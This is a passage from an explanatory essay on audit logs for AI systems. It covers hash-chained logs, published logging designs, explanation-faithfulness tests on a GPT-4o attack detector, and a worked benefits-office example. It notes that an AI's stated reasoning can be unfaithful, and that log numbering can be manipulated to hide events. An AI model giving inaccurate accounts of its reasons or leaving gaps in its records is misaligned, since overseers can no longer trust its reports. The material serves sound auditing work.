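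An unchanged log can still be incomplete, because a hash chain contains no trace of an event that nobody recorded. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission community site by the maker of a logging tool, recommends numbering the entries and marking the last one. In its example, a log has entries 0 and 2, and the check reports that entry 1 is missing. The check can find such a gap only if the software assigned a number to the missing event. An operator who controls the numbering could skip an event and give its number to the next one.

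Zhao therefore compares the log with a record that the agent doesn't write. In a constructed example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one email, but the server that issues approvals has no record of it, so the claim is false. For another email, the server's log is lost, so the verdict is undecidable. The benefits office could similarly compare its log with the case-management system. If the system holds 412 notes from the assistant and the log holds 409 runs, three runs are missing from the log. Discarded drafts never reach that system, but the provider's billing records might show them.

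#### Integrity and faithfulness

Suppose the model copied its sentence from the sample note but gave the attendance sheet as its reason. The office hashes that explanation and sends the hash to an outside service the same day. A year later, the hash still matches, which proves that the explanation hasn't changed, even though it is wrong. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes storing such hashes on a blockchain, states that they can support proof of a record's existence and integrity but don't automatically prove its authorship, truthfulness or correctness.

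Early hashing does have one benefit for explanations. If the office recorded its tests before the claimant complained, the auditor knows that the complaint didn't influence which results the office kept. To get this benefit, the office must include all its attempts in the protected record.

### Published designs and their tests

The published designs differ in what they log and how much testing supports them.

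| Design | Proposed contents of the log | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | Versions, settings, approvals, and codes for requests and responses | Working code and a small example log |
| Tallam | Who delegated authority, which rules applied, the decision and the outcome | Partial implementation with 1,000 synthetic workflows |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning | Survey of current practices, with no test of the design |
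| Attack detector | Label, reason, cited evidence and a suggested change | Removal tests on two public datasets |

Ojewale and colleagues cover the largest part of a model's history, from training data to incidents after release. Their design also records human decisions, such as who approved a new version and under what conditions. Their code shows that developers can add such a log to common tools with few changes. They leave for future work the study of how auditors use these logs. By default, the code that monitors a running service stores hashes of requests and responses, and it can hide even a short preview. An auditor could use the hashes to confirm that a copy of the benefits file was genuine, but would have to get the copy from another, more restricted log.

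Tallam's design is for agents that act on an organisation's systems. One component decides whether an action is allowed, and others enforce that decision across the network, identities, devices and data. An auditor can repeat the decision from the stored record because the rules always give the same result for the same inputs. The record shows why the system allowed an action, but not why the model proposed it. The architecture explicitly leaves the model's behaviour out of scope.

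Tallam reports that when the software reconstructed events from incomplete records in 1,000 synthetic workflows, it never left out an action that had occurred. The paper's definition also requires the range of possible actions to narrow as more records arrive, but Tallam reports that the reconstruction "never shrinks", so it is unclear whether the test measured that property. The software has not yet been fully tested with a working agent.

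The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities from an international meeting of AI safety researchers, companies and governments. Its companion report on AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability, whether people can reconstruct what an agent did, from legibility, whether people can understand it. It also cites research showing that written reasoning is not always faithful.

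However, its logging advice partly mixes events with explanations. It recommends that developers record reasoning traces, including "the influence of retrieved information on decisions". Software can record which passages it retrieved and what the model wrote about them, but their influence has to be inferred, so it needs the same labels and tests as any other explanation.

#### The attack detector

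*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the other designs in testing explanations. In the study, GPT-4o classified messages between industrial machines as normal or critical. Each message was a string of six fields, such as the type of command and the time since the previous message. In a second request, the model copied the fields that supposedly supported its label but could not change the label.

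Every cited field appeared in the input. When Kong and colleagues gave the classifier only the cited fields, it chose the same label with no drop in its stated confidence in 95.64% of cases. When they removed the cited fields instead, the label changed in 73.15% of cases.

The second average combines very different rates for the two labels. Removing the evidence changed 95.27% of critical labels but only 44.19% of normal ones. More than half of the messages that the model called normal therefore kept that label without the fields it cited. The remaining fields may have been enough, as with the duplicate sentences in the benefits file. The model also suggested one change to each message to reverse its label, but only 23.43% of these changes worked.

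A log should store the test result for each explanation, because an analyst who knew only the 73% average would trust the evidence for normal messages too much. Deleting randomly chosen fields for comparison would make the results easier to interpret, since deleting half of a six-field message might change its label no matter which fields are deleted.

These tests also had only two possible labels, so they needed no scalarizer. None of the four designs comes with a test on free-form output like a case note, or with evidence that the design helps auditors reach better conclusions.

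### Two records of the same note

Suppose the claimant's file contains only the three sentences from the earlier example: A on the attendance sheet, B in the letter, and the minor note C. The remaining details below are invented. A misleading record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Note | The claimant missed two appointments. |
| AI explanation | Based on the attendance sheet |
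| Confidence | 94% |
| Sources | Attendance sheet, 4 March and 18 March |
| Status | Verified, tamper-proof |

Every entry could have been made in good faith. A search tool might have matched the sheet to the draft, and the 94% might measure how similar the two texts are. "Verified" might refer to the hash. But together the entries suggest to an auditor that someone confirmed with 94% certainty that the sheet caused the sentence.

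A better record separates the run from the explanations:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Run** | |
| Time and model | 25 March 2026, 10:14; provider's full version identifier |
| Input | Complete prompt, with instructions version 12 (including a sample note) and sentences A, B and C in order |
| Settings and tools | Temperature 1, no fixed seed; no search and no tool calls |
| Output | Three drafts with token log-probabilities; the caseworker chose the second and made no edits |
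| **Check against the file** | |
| Does the file support the note? | Yes. The attendance sheet has "did not attend" for both dates. |
| **Explanation 1** | |
| Kind | Self-explanation, in answer to a separate request after the draft |
| Text | "The attendance sheet shows two missed appointments." |
| Test | 41 of 50 new drafts from the original file reported two missed appointments, and 2 of 50 did after the office changed A and B to "attended" |
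| **Explanation 2** | |
| Kind and method | Input attribution by deletion, on 25 March 2026 with the same model version |
| Scalarizer | Log-probability of the note's first sentence |
| Sources | A, B and C; instructions not scored |
| Runs | Six versions of the file, three runs each; repeats differed by less than 0.1 |
| Results | Full file −2; without A −2; without B −2; without C −4; without A and B −12; empty file −14 |
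| Reading | Removing A or B alone had no measurable effect. Removing both made the sentence about 22,000 times less likely. |
| **Explanation 3** | |
| Kind and method | Input attribution by text similarity, with ten drafts for each version of the file |
| Result | Ranked C first, but drafts from the same file differed by more than the scores did. Kept as inconclusive. |
| **Limits** | |
| Not tested | Whether the sample note affected the wording |
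| Not established | Whether the model used A, B or both in the original run |
| Integrity | Outside timestamp for the whole record on 25 March. This doesn't test the explanations. |

An auditor can conclude from this record that the file supports the statement and that the drafts depend on the file's attendance information, but not that the model relied on the attendance sheet rather than the letter. The stated reason passed its test in that the statement nearly always disappeared when the absences were removed. But the test changed both sentences, so it doesn't confirm the part of the reason that refers to the sheet.

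The better record is also much longer. Most readers would need only the check against the file, the reading of explanation 2 and the limits. The other entries are for someone who wants to challenge those lines.

### Privacy, storage and the cost of reruns

The complete input is the most useful log entry for an auditor, but it also poses the greatest risk to the claimant. It may include medical letters and details about relatives, and logging it creates another copy that someone could steal or misuse. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs become targets for attack. Ojewale and colleagues recommend minimizing personal content and preferring metadata to raw text. They also warn against using logs to monitor workers, which is a concern if the log shows how quickly each caseworker approves drafts.

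Redacting the logged input conflicts with repeatability. Replacing the claimant's name with "[NAME]" protects her privacy, but a rerun then uses a different input and can't show whether her name affected the draft. A hash can't replace the file either, because no one can reconstruct the text from it. One compromise is to give most reviewers a redacted copy and keep the full input in a separate encrypted store, with a record of everyone who opens it. If the case-management system keeps old versions of documents, the log can hold a hash and a reference to the version the model used instead of a second copy.

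Deletion is difficult if personal text is part of a hash chain. Tallam notes that an organisation must either keep enough of the hashes to verify the remaining entries or accept a date before which no one can check the chain. If the chain contains only hashes, the office can delete the text at the end of its retention period and leave the chain intact. But short texts are easy to guess from their hashes, since anyone can hash "The claimant missed two appointments" and look for a match. Adding a long, secret random value to each text before hashing prevents this, and the office can delete that value along with the text.

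Storage space is a smaller problem. An input of 10,000 tokens takes about 40 kilobytes, so 100,000 inputs of that size would take about 4 gigabytes. The probabilities of the tokens in a 300-token draft add about a kilobyte. Storing the probability of every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary at each step would take about 60 megabytes per draft, or 6 terabytes for 100,000 drafts, and few audits would need that data.

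Reruns cost more. Kong and colleagues give GPT-4o's list prices as $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, one 300-token draft from a 10,000-token input costs about 2.8 cents. Generating 32 more drafts for an attribution method would add about 90 cents per note, or about $90,000 for 100,000 notes. Testing 200 disputed notes with 100 runs each would cost about $560. Newer models have different prices, and discounts for repeated input could lower these totals, but testing every note would still cost many times more than generating it.

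It therefore makes sense to record every run fully but compute explanations for only some. The office could test a random sample of notes, chosen without regard to the model's stated reasons, and every note that contributes to a serious decision. It could leave the rest until someone disputes them. The provider may retire the model before then, so a retirement notice should prompt the office to test any important notes that claimants can still challenge.
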